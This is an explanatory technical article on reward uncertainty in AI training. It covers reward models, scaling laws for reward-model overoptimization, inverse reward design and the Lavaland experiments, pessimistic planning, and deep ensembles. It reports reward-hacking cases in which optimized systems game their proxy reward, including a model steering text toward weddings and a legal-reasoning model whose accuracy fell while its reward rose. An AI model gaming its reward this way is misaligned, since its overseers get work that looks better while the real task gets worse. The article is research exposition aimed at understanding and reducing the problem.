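# Reward uncertainty and ensembles, from inverse reward design to language-model reward models

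## What does it mean to treat a reward as uncertain?

Reward uncertainty is an approach to building AI systems that learn by maximizing a score, called the reward. Usually the reward defines the task, and whatever earns more of it counts as better. Reward uncertainty treats the reward only as evidence about what people want, and that evidence can be thin or misleading. The system works with a range of possible rewards and, in most versions, avoids behaviour that does well under some of them and badly under others. Researchers developed the approach in small simulated worlds and later applied it to language models, where the reward often comes from a neural network trained on human judgements.

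The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The system's policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a robot, the situation might be its position on a map and the action a step north. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over responses to that prompt.

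The true reward is what the designer, or the people giving feedback, want. Nobody can write it down in full, and the system never observes it. Training instead uses a proxy reward, which is either written or learned. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It repeats a standard example of how the two can differ, in which a vacuum cleaner ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. This increases the proxy (dust collected) without making the floor any cleaner.

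### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers learn one from examples of human choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, they optimize the language model to increase that number. Developers now combine this recipe with other methods in the later stages of training, notably reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert thinks the recipe is mainly useful for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

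The bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The formula then gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two responses with equal scores should each be chosen half the time. With a lead of 1, the higher-scoring response should be chosen about 73% of the time, and with a lead of 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each pair adds a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied this loss to rankings. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to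 a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine a zero point. InstructGPT's developers chose one themselves, shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

### Two ways to optimize against it

Best-of-n is the simpler method. For each prompt, it draws n responses from the language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the language model's weights.

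Reinforcement learning changes the weights, raising the probability of responses that score well. Because the reward model learned from responses of a certain kind, its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from that kind, and developers usually charge the policy for moving. With π₀ for the starting policy and π for the new one, the objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

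The expectation is over responses drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π₀ rarely produced. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. The objective has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. A large β keeps the policy close to π₀, while a small one concentrates probability on the responses the reward model scores highest, whether or not those scores are right.

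Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses, and KL divergence is a rough common scale for measuring that shift. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which earlier work had treated as its exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost always, so the divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when no single response is likely and n is not too large, as is usual for long free text. It gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, so in these cases divergence grows very slowly with the number of samples.

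### Overoptimization and the gold-model method

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case in which a GPT model, optimized against a reward model that favoured positive sentiment, came to steer every text towards a wedding party because descriptions of weddings scored very well. *Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a recent case in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between the 15th and the 45th training step, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.50 to 0.33. After training, accuracy on a larger pool of 320 examples was 0.43 below its starting level, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legalese.

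Unlike legal answers, most of what people want from a language model can't be checked against a key, and asking people to rate responses at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold scores played no part in the optimization, so any gap between the proxy and gold scores measured how far the policy had gone wrong by optimizing for the proxy.

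Two formulas fitted the gold scores. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting score set to zero, they are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the one that weights the divergence penalty above. Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly optimization then lowers it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Halving β therefore doubles the best attainable gain under best-of-n, which is why work on overoptimization so often tries to shrink β.

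Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies gave smoothly better curves. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner along the same curve without raising the curve, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also warned against comparing methods by divergence, since reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain.

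Their explanation of α and β bears on what uncertainty estimates could achieve. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among responses whose proxy score is a given amount above average, the true reward is above its own average by only a fraction of that amount, on average Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, two thirds of the apparent gain is real. Such noise can flatten the curve of true reward against proxy score, but it can't make the curve fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, even far beyond the point where it helps. A method that could recognize unfamiliar responses would target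 these errors.

The gold-model method may miss faults that people would notice, because a gold model and its proxies are networks of the same family and may share those faults. It also leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to be capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and they cautioned that the curves might not hold for systems that are.

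Later work has built on these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model, although a quadratic in d did about as well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how overoptimization depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to establish. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), there is no more information for further optimization to use. Their experiments used a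 gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the data grew from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but the exact shape matters less than how slowly the score rises. The five-hundredfold increase in data raises √log M by only about 40%.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change how responses are ranked, so optimization does no harm. Whether a proxy's error does harm depends on which responses it favours.

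### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's uncertainty can come from lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty, or from chance or noise, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. More data would reduce only the epistemic kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds on both questions. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

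Preference data contain plenty of aleatoric uncertainty. The labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed only about 73% of the time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, simulate such disagreement in a gold-model experiment by flipping a quarter of the labels. Epistemic uncertainty is greatest for responses unlike any that the labellers compared, and heavy optimization tends to produce such responses.

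The Bradley–Terry formula can represent the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. If a thousand people split evenly between two responses, a good reward model gives them equal scores. If nobody has compared similar responses, the model still returns two scores, which may be equal or far apart, with no indication that they are guesses. *RewardUQ* (2026) observes that most reward models return only such scores and overlook the epistemic uncertainty that comes from limited feedback.

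The common remedy is an ensemble of several networks trained for the same task with different random seeds or data. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by treating variance across networks as epistemic and variance across human annotators as aleatoric. It also states an assumption that much other work leaves implicit, which is that the error in the reward is bounded by some function of the measured uncertainty. This assumption matters because, if all the networks make the same mistake, they agree, and the measured uncertainty is small where the error is large.

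Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that the distinction matters when a system can refuse to decide, wait or collect more data, but may not matter when it must decide immediately.

### When uncertainty changes a decision

Maximizing expected reward, the obvious way to use a proper distribution over possible rewards, discards the uncertainty because only the mean reward affects the system's choice.

A robot might have to choose between two routes when two candidate rewards, A and B, are equally likely to be the true one.

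| | Value under A | Value under B | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown route | +10 | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| Known route | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward takes the unknown route, because its expected reward is 3 and the known route is worth 2. It would make the same choice if it were certain the unknown route was worth exactly 3, so the spread between +10 and −4 doesn't affect its decision. A robot that maximizes the worst-case reward takes the known route, because the unknown route could be worth −4.

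*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved that, for sequences of decisions, the policy with the highest average value over all candidate rewards is also the best policy under the mean reward. A policy's total value is the sum over states of each state's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it, with later visits counting for less. This sum is linear in the rewards, so the policy's average value over all candidate rewards equals its value under the mean reward. The argument is shorter for a language model because the response is the only decision. A KL penalty doesn't change the result because the penalty doesn't contain the reward.

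But it matters which mean one uses. Aouad and colleagues show, within their model, that if each response's proxy score were its exact average over all rewards consistent with the data, weighted by their probability, then any policy derived from the data would have the same expected proxy reward and expected true reward. There would be no overoptimization on average. A response unlike anything in the data would already score close to the general average, with no need for an extra penalty. Real reward models are far from this exact average. A single network gives only one guess at the reward, and averaging five networks still gives a rough estimate. Coste and colleagues point out that one member that greatly overrates a response can raise the average enough for the policy to exploit it. Pessimism, which means optimizing a low estimate of the reward instead of the average, can therefore help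 even a designer who is indifferent to risk, because it corrects for averages that are too high on responses unlike the data. For language models, this is arguably a better reason than risk aversion to use pessimism.

Pessimism, unlike averaging, can change the robot's choice when a constant is added to one candidate reward. Comparisons don't fix a reward's zero point, so reward B in the table fits the same data if 7 is added to both routes. The unknown route is then worth 10 or 3 and the known route 2 or 9. The means still differ by 1 in favour of the unknown route, but the worst cases are now 3 for the unknown route and 2 for the known one, so the cautious robot switches although no preference has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem with their robot and dealt with it by measuring every candidate reward from a common reference point, such as the value of staying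 at the start.

A designer can also choose a level of caution between the average and the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the mean with the average over a chosen share of the worst cases and let the designer set the balance. In the route example, a weight of λ on the mean and 1 − λ on the worst case gives the unknown route a value of 7λ − 4, so the robot takes it only if λ exceeds 6/7. The right setting depends on the stakes. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road should slow down or go round it, while a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can carry on. Even for the car, Brown and colleagues note, pure caution can lead to absurd behaviour, such as never merging onto a busy highway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same criticism of their own method, since a robot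 that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

Uncertainty can change behaviour in one other way, which requires no aversion to risk. If the robot can find out which reward is the true one before it chooses, it will take the unknown route under A and the known one under B, for an average reward of 6 instead of 3. An answer from the designer is therefore worth up to 3 units of reward, but a robot that knew only the mean would have no reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this reasoning to human control. A robot may act, switch itself off, or leave the decision to a person. If it knows that the action is worth U, and the person allows it with probability p, then leaving the decision to the person has an expected value of pU. This is never more than the larger of U, from acting, and 0, from switching off. Leaving the decision to the person is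 better only if the robot is unsure what the person wants and the person decides at least somewhat rationally.

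## How does inverse reward design infer what the designer meant?

A robot needs a set of candidate rewards, and some idea of how probable each one is, to be cautious about its reward. Inverse reward design starts with a broad set of candidates and infers their probabilities from the reward the designer wrote and the environment she wrote it for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the method with a designer, Alice, whose robot must cross open ground to reach a target. Alice expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward still gives lava some value, perhaps zero, so a robot that took the reward literally might drive straight in.

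Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy reward if it produces behaviour in the training environment that serves her real goals. If two proxies send the robot along the same path in training, they are equally good evidence of what she wants, whatever values they give to things that training lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot likewise interprets the designer's reward by comparing it with the rewards she could have written instead.

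The assumption fits what is known of designers' habits fairly well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published work on self-driving cars, and researchers behind eight publications described how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight publications had used some form of trial and error, with the researchers adjusting the reward until the learning algorithm produced driving that satisfied them. Designers who work this way have good evidence about behaviour in the situations they tried, but little about behaviour in other situations.

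### From a written reward to a distribution

The method describes each path ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of cells of each terrain that the path crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the path's total reward is w·φ(ξ), the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Write w* for the true weights, w̃ for the proxy weights, and F(w̃) for the average features of the robot's path when it optimizes w̃ in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

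P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·F(w̃))

The product w*·F(w̃) is the true reward that the proxy earns in training. The constant β expresses how good the designer is at her job. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each candidate w, given the proxy:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·F(w̃)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, before the robot takes the proxy into account. The normalizer Z(w) sums exp(β · w·F(v)) over every proxy v the designer could have written. It measures how well she could have done with other proxies if w were the true reward.

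A small example shows why the normalizer matters. Suppose a dirt cell is worth −1, a grass cell −1 or −3, and a lava cell −10, 0 or +10. All six combinations are equally likely at first, and Alice could write any of them as her proxy. The training map has two routes to the target, one over six dirt cells and the other over two dirt cells and two grass cells. Alice writes −3 for grass and 0 for lava, and the robot takes the dirt route.

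The dirt route is worth −6 under either grass weight, so the exponential in the numerator is the same for both, and all the evidence comes from Z(w). If grass is worth −3, the other route is worth −8 and Alice's proxy led to the better one. If grass is worth −1, the other route is worth −4 and her proxy led to the worse one. With β = 1, the probability that she would write this proxy is about 0.29 if grass is worth −3 and 0.04 if it is worth −1. Observing the proxy therefore raises the probability that grass is worth −3 from 50% to 88%. With β = 3, that probability would rise to more than 99%.

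Neither training route crosses lava, so the lava weight affects neither the numerator nor Z(w), and each of its three values keeps its prior probability of one third. This holds because the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others. If the prior instead assumed that designers who dislike grass also tend to dislike lava, evidence about the grass weight would also be evidence about the lava weight.

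The result would be the same if Alice had written −10 for lava as a deliberate warning. Whatever she writes about things absent from training has no effect, however carefully she chose it. For the robot to act on a warning, the designer has to include the danger in the training environment.

### Two approximations

Z(w) is infeasible to compute outside such small examples. It covers an infinite set of possible proxies, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways around this problem.

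One is to draw a limited number of proxies v₁, v₂ and so on at random, plan a path for each, and add up their terms:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β · w·F(w)) + Σᵢ exp(β · w·F(vᵢ))

The robot needs to plan for each sampled proxy only once, because it can reuse the resulting features for every candidate w. The extra term at the front treats the candidate itself as a proxy. Including it improved the results, probably because the largest term usually dominates a sum of exponentials, and no proxy can lead to more reward under w than w itself does (Hadfield-Menell, 2021, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*).

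The other approximation adds up over paths instead of proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This normalizer comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The version used here assumes that a demonstrator takes each path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's reward. With this substitution, the posterior is exactly what the robot would infer from β demonstrations whose features match F(w̃). The robot works out how the reward Alice wrote would make it behave in training, then infers the reward she meant as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times, where a larger β means more trust in her as a designer. In the example above, the substitution gives the same 88%, because equal numbers of proxies lead to each route. In general the two normalizers give different answers, partly because the true one counts a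 path more heavily when many proxies lead to it.

### Planning for the worst case

Now suppose the robot faces a new map, where it can reach the target by crossing either two cells of dirt and one of lava, or six cells of dirt.

| | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava route | −12 | −2 | +8 | −2 | −12 |
| Dirt route | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

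A robot that takes Alice's proxy literally crosses the lava, since her weight of 0 makes that route worth −2. A robot that uses the posterior but maximizes the average reward does the same, since the average leaves out the uncertainty. Only the robot that plans for the worst case takes the dirt route.

In practice, the robot draws several weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, so the number of draws affects how cautious it is. In this example, a single draw has a one-in-three chance of making lava harmful, while ten draws have a 98% chance of including at least one such weight. Hadfield-Menell notes that the worst of a sample tends to lie near a low percentile of the whole distribution, and that this percentile depends on the sample size.

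### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that optimized the proxy literally with robots that planned for the worst case after applying inverse reward design with each of the two approximations. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava.

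In the side-effect condition, as in the worked example, the robot had a feature that detected lava, but no training map triggered it.

The reward-hacking condition gave the robot two sensors, each of which labelled terrain as grass, dirt or target. They always agreed in training, and the proxy put weight on only one of them. On the test maps, that sensor labelled lava as target, while the other labelled it as grass. A robot that followed the proxy literally might therefore head for lava. But because the sensors agreed in training, a reward that used the second sensor, or any mixture of the two, would have produced the same behaviour there. Suppose a target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2. A lava cell is then worth between −0.2 and 1, depending on the mixture, while a real target is always worth 1, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes to the real target.

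Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both conditions. The paper presents the rates only as bar charts, but it describes the avoidance as reliable in these simple cases. The same method thus dealt with both a danger the designer forgot and a measurement that stopped tracking what she cared about.

Both conditions are artificially easy, because a robot rarely has a detector for exactly the thing its designer forgot. In two harder conditions, no feature indicated lava. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended proxy gave +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the experimenters implemented it in two ways. For the raw-observation version, they fitted a linear function of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. For the classifier version, they trained a classifier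 to distinguish those terrains and attached the rewards to its output.

With raw observations, the results were close to those of the simple conditions. Roughly, this is because three terrains determine only a few combinations of the 50 weights. Many sets of weights would have produced the same behaviour in training, and some give lava a very low value, so the worst-case planner avoids lava even without a feature for it.

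Every method did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had to assign each lava cell to one of the three terrains it knew, and a single cell labelled as a target was enough to attract the robot. If the classifier chose among its labels at random, a map with five lava cells would contain at least one false target 87% of the time. Inverse reward design did worse because the proxy now depended on the 50 numbers in a non-linear way, while the candidate rewards were linear. The inference had to find a linear reward that reproduced the training behaviour, then work out how uncertain that reward was. Finding such a reward was much easier when the proxy was itself linear. Later systems may face the same problem, because their learned rewards are seldom linear in anything simple.

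The measure also favours caution because it counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. Avoiding unfamiliar terrain is also always right in Lavaland, because the only unfamiliar terrain there is harmful.

### One worst case per step or per route

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several ways of planning for the worst case. The robot can judge each route by the single sampled reward that is worst for the route as a whole:

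choose ξ to maximize minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

Or it can take the worst sampled reward separately for each state s on the route:

choose ξ to maximize Σₛ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s)

Taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole route, and this choice made the biggest difference of any tested. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests that sampling may be the reason. To protect the robot from several unfamiliar terrains, the whole-route version needs one sampled reward that is pessimistic about all of them at once. The step-by-step version can use a different pessimistic sample for each terrain. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sample makes each terrain harmful with an independent probability of one third. Among ten samples, the chance that at least one makes all three harmful is about 31%. The chance that each terrain is harmful in at least one sample is about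 95%.

Planning is also simpler, since each state has a fixed pessimistic reward and ordinary methods apply. However, the robot may guard against a combination of harms that no candidate contains. If one candidate makes sand harmful and mud good, and another makes mud harmful and sand good, the robot treats both as harmful when it evaluates a path across them. The advantage may shrink with a better sample of the posterior, because it comes partly from compensating for a poor sample.

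The comparison used the same side-effect and reward-hacking conditions as the main experiment, so some of the method's lead over the literal robot may come from choosing the planner based on results in those conditions.

### Rewards need a reference point

In the earlier choice between a known and an unknown route, adding a constant to one candidate reward changed the cautious robot's decision. The way the designer happens to encode the features can have the same effect. Suppose she subtracts two dirt cells and one lava cell from the feature counts of every route on the new map. The lava route's features are now all zero. The difference between the two routes is the same as before under every candidate reward, but the table becomes

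| | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirt route | +6 | −4 | −14 | −4 | −14 |

The means still differ by 4, but the lava route now has the better worst case. Whichever route has features of zero looks perfectly safe, and the cautious robot chooses another route only if that route is better under every candidate.

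The designer's proxy can't determine which encoding is right, just as comparisons can't determine a reward model's zero point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that adding a constant to the features of every training path leaves the posterior unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(w) by the same factor. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell attributes the difficulty to approximate inference and suggests that the discrepancies would cancel in a perfect posterior. They don't cancel in this example, where the posterior is exact, so the problem seems to lie in worst-case planning itself.

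The remedy is to subtract a reference value cᵢ from each candidate's score, so that the robot maximizes minᵢ (wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references:

- **The starting state.** Every candidate gives it a value of zero, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **The training behaviour.** Every candidate gives a value of zero to the features F(w̃), so an uncertain robot tries to do something that resembles what it would have done in training.
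- **The other available paths.** The reference is the logarithm of ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ. Each path's score is then the log-probability that someone who wanted wᵢ would take it, which allows for how much reward the map offers under each candidate.

The training behaviour worked best as the reference point in Lavaland. In the worked example, the training path crossed six cells of dirt and was worth −6 under every candidate reward. Relative to that path, the dirt route scores 0 and the lava route scores −6 in the worst case. These scores do not depend on how the designer encodes the features, as long as she encodes both maps the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed the Lavaland result to the similarity between training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a path like those it knew. They expected the best reference point to vary with the situation.

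*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a similar reference for learning from demonstrations. The robot compares its performance under each candidate reward with that of a human demonstrator. Where the candidates disagree about a state, the robot does best to copy the demonstrator, which guarantees a difference of zero in performance. Where the candidates agree, it can still outperform the demonstrator by visiting good states more often and bad states less often.

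An older approach needs no fixed reference. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares each policy with the best policy for the same candidate reward and minimizes the largest shortfall, or regret. Shifting the features changes both policies' values equally, so the choice stays the same. But regret counts a missed benefit as heavily as a harm. In the worked example, the lava route's largest regret is 6 (if lava is worth −10) and the dirt route's is 14 (if lava is worth +10), so a robot that minimizes its largest regret crosses the lava. A reference point determines what the robot treats as safe, and the designer has to choose it herself because it can't be calculated from her proxy.

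### Trials with human designers

The Lavaland experiments had no human designers, but Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested the inference with people in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. They showed 30 online participants the path a robot should take on each of five grid maps, and the participants adjusted the reward's weights with sliders until the robot followed that path. Each participant did this twice, once with a single reward for all five maps and once with a separate reward for each map. The experimenters then measured regret, the amount of true reward the robot lost compared with the best possible path, on 100 new maps.

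Applying inverse reward design to the single reward gave lower regret than optimizing that reward literally, and combining the five separate rewards lowered regret further. The robot combines them by multiplying their likelihoods, so a candidate reward is probable only if it explains the behaviour that each of the five produced on its own map. In a second study, 60 participants set rewards for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase, and separate rewards again did better than a single one. Averaged over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51% less time than designing a single one and gave 70% lower regret.

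These robots planned with the mean of the posterior and used no pessimism. The gain came entirely from a better estimate of what the designer wanted, so inverse reward design can be useful even to someone who rejects worst-case planning. In further trials, separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types, and made little difference when it contained two or all five. Regret was also lower on maps where few rewards would produce the right path. Such maps are harder for the designer, but her answer rules out more candidate rewards.

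The participants could see the right path and only had to reproduce it. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that real designers have to work out the desired behaviour themselves. The studies are therefore good evidence that the inference works in new layouts, but weaker evidence that it handles things nobody foresaw.

### When the assumptions fail

If the unfamiliar cells in the worked example were gold worth +10 each, the training evidence, the posterior and the table would not change, so the robot would still take the dirt route and miss a gain of 14. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls this "blindness to success". Brown and colleagues' proposal to balance the average and worst cases reduces the problem, and did better overall in their tests than methods that used only one of the two. But the robot still needs new information to distinguish gold from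 lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected it to come from follow-up questions to the designer. Later versions of the method, such as those in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), include such questions.

The model of the designer is also optimistic. It assumes that her mistakes are random and independent, and that a mistake is less likely the more true reward it would lose in training. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched experts design rewards and found that they shared a habit of judging how good each action was in each state, although a learning algorithm maximizes the total reward over time. A designer with this habit might give a small bonus for every step on dirt, because dirt is a good place to be, and so reward the robot for wandering.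 Booth and colleagues also found that the experts overfitted their rewards.

Shared habits do the most damage when the robot combines several proxies, because multiplying their likelihoods treats each proxy as independent evidence. In the worked example, one proxy makes a grass weight of −3 about 7 times as probable as −1. Five proxies from five similar maps would make it about 22,000 times as probable. If all five reflect the same mistaken habit, the last four add hardly any information, but the posterior still puts almost all its probability on the wrong answer. Pessimism then offers little protection, because the samples are unlikely to include the true reward.

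More basically, the set of candidates must include the true reward or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that perceives terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, where probably no linear reward expresses what the designer wants. The robot's uncertainty can then be misleadingly low. Suppose the colour of lava is exactly halfway between the colours of dirt and the target. Every linear reward then gives lava the average of the other two values. If training has fixed dirt at 0.1 and the target at 1, every remaining candidate gives lava 0.55, so the worst case is as wrong as the average.

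A richer set of candidate rewards helps with this, and the designer can still write simple proxies because the inference uses only the behaviour that a proxy produces. Mindermann and colleagues used a simulated designer's choices among linear rewards to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features.

The computation is harder to avoid, because each evaluation of a new candidate reward function can require the robot to solve a planning problem. This is quick on a small grid but impractical in a complex environment. Brown and colleagues describe the same obstacle for Bayesian methods that learn from demonstrations, where repeated planning makes it hard to compute a posterior at all in complex control tasks.

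## How did deep reinforcement learning use disagreement between networks?

A robot can compute a distribution over rewards on a small grid with a handful of terrain weights. When a neural network learns the reward from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours, the robot no longer has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of people's choices under any candidate. But the distribution is now hard to compute for another reason: each candidate is a complete setting of the network's weights, and there may be millions of weights.

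In principle, Bayes' rule applies as before. With w for the weights and D for the data, the prediction for a new input x averages over every setting of the weights, in proportion to its posterior probability:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) · P(w | D) dw

For a neural network this integral has no closed form. The posterior has one dimension for each weight and many separate peaks, so researchers can at best draw samples from it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using a method that can need tens of thousands of passes through the training data to produce a single sample. They ran it on 512 of Google's specialized chips for fairly small image and text classifiers. They meant the samples as a standard for judging methods that need less computation, and did not propose that anyone train networks this way.

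### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a much cheaper substitute. They trained about five networks for the same task, starting each from different random weights and shuffling the examples differently for each. They averaged the predictions and treated the spread as part of the uncertainty. If network m predicts a mean μₘ and a noise variance σₘ², the variance of the combined prediction is

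average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ

The first term is the noise that the networks predict in the answer, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The second is their disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks each predict a noise variance of 1. If their predicted answers are all 2, the total variance is 1. If their answers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean is still 2 but the total variance is 3.

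Statisticians traditionally make the members of an ensemble differ by bootstrapping, which trains each one on a random sample drawn from the data with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling the data provided enough variety.

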